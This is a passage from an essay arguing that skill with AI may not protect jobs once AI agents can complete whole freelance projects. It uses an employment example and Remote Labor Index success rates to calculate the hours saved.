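Now the second firm follows his advice. Each firm sells 100 units again and needs about eight people. The second firm has saved its business and can rehire one person, but the first no longer needs two of its ten, even though they were already using AI. Total employment at the two firms falls from 20 before AI to 17 when one firm has it and 16 when both do, even though adopting AI was the right decision for each.

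These examples assume that a person does the work with AI's help. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* to measure how often AI can do a whole piece of work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients have paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. That figure is more than a year old and AI agents have improved since, so it makes sense to consider what a much higher rate would mean.

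Suppose that a project takes a professional 10 hours and that checking an AI's attempt takes one hour. Suppose also that the checks are always right and that a professional redoes every failed project from scratch. For 100 projects, with an invented rate of 40% for comparison, the hours are these:

| AI's success rate | Hours of checking | Hours of redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
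| 2.5% | 100 | 975 | 1,075 |
| 40% | 100 | 600 | 700 |

On these assumptions, handing whole projects to AI in October 2025 would have added 75 hours of work, but at a success rate of 40% it would save 30% of the work. Botti wrote his foreword more than a year before the index appeared, when it was reasonable to think of AI as a tool that people use in their work, not as something that could do the work without them.

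Knowing how to use AI does not protect a freelance designer whose client gives the project directly to an AI agent. No rival designer with better AI skills has taken the job. Botti's claim would still hold if the client counted as the person who uses AI. But there is nearly always some person or company behind an AI system, so on that reading the claim can hardly be false and no longer reassures the designer.

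The best reply on Botti's side is that a job involves more than completing projects. A freelance project starts with a brief and ends with a delivery, but a designer also has to find out what a client wants when the client can't explain it, notice when the brief is a mistake, and answer for the result. Belle likewise argues that technology alone cannot settle whom to hold accountable for decisions that affect people's lives. Even at a 40% success rate, the AI would fall short on six projects in ten, and somebody would have to recognise and fix the failures. People who know both the trade and the AI are best placed to do that, so learning to use AI is good advice for most workers, even in a shrinking trade.

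This reply gets weaker as the success rate rises. At 90%, the 100 projects in the table would take 200 hours, with half of that time spent on checking. If demand stayed fixed, two people could then do the work of ten, however good the other eight were at using AI.
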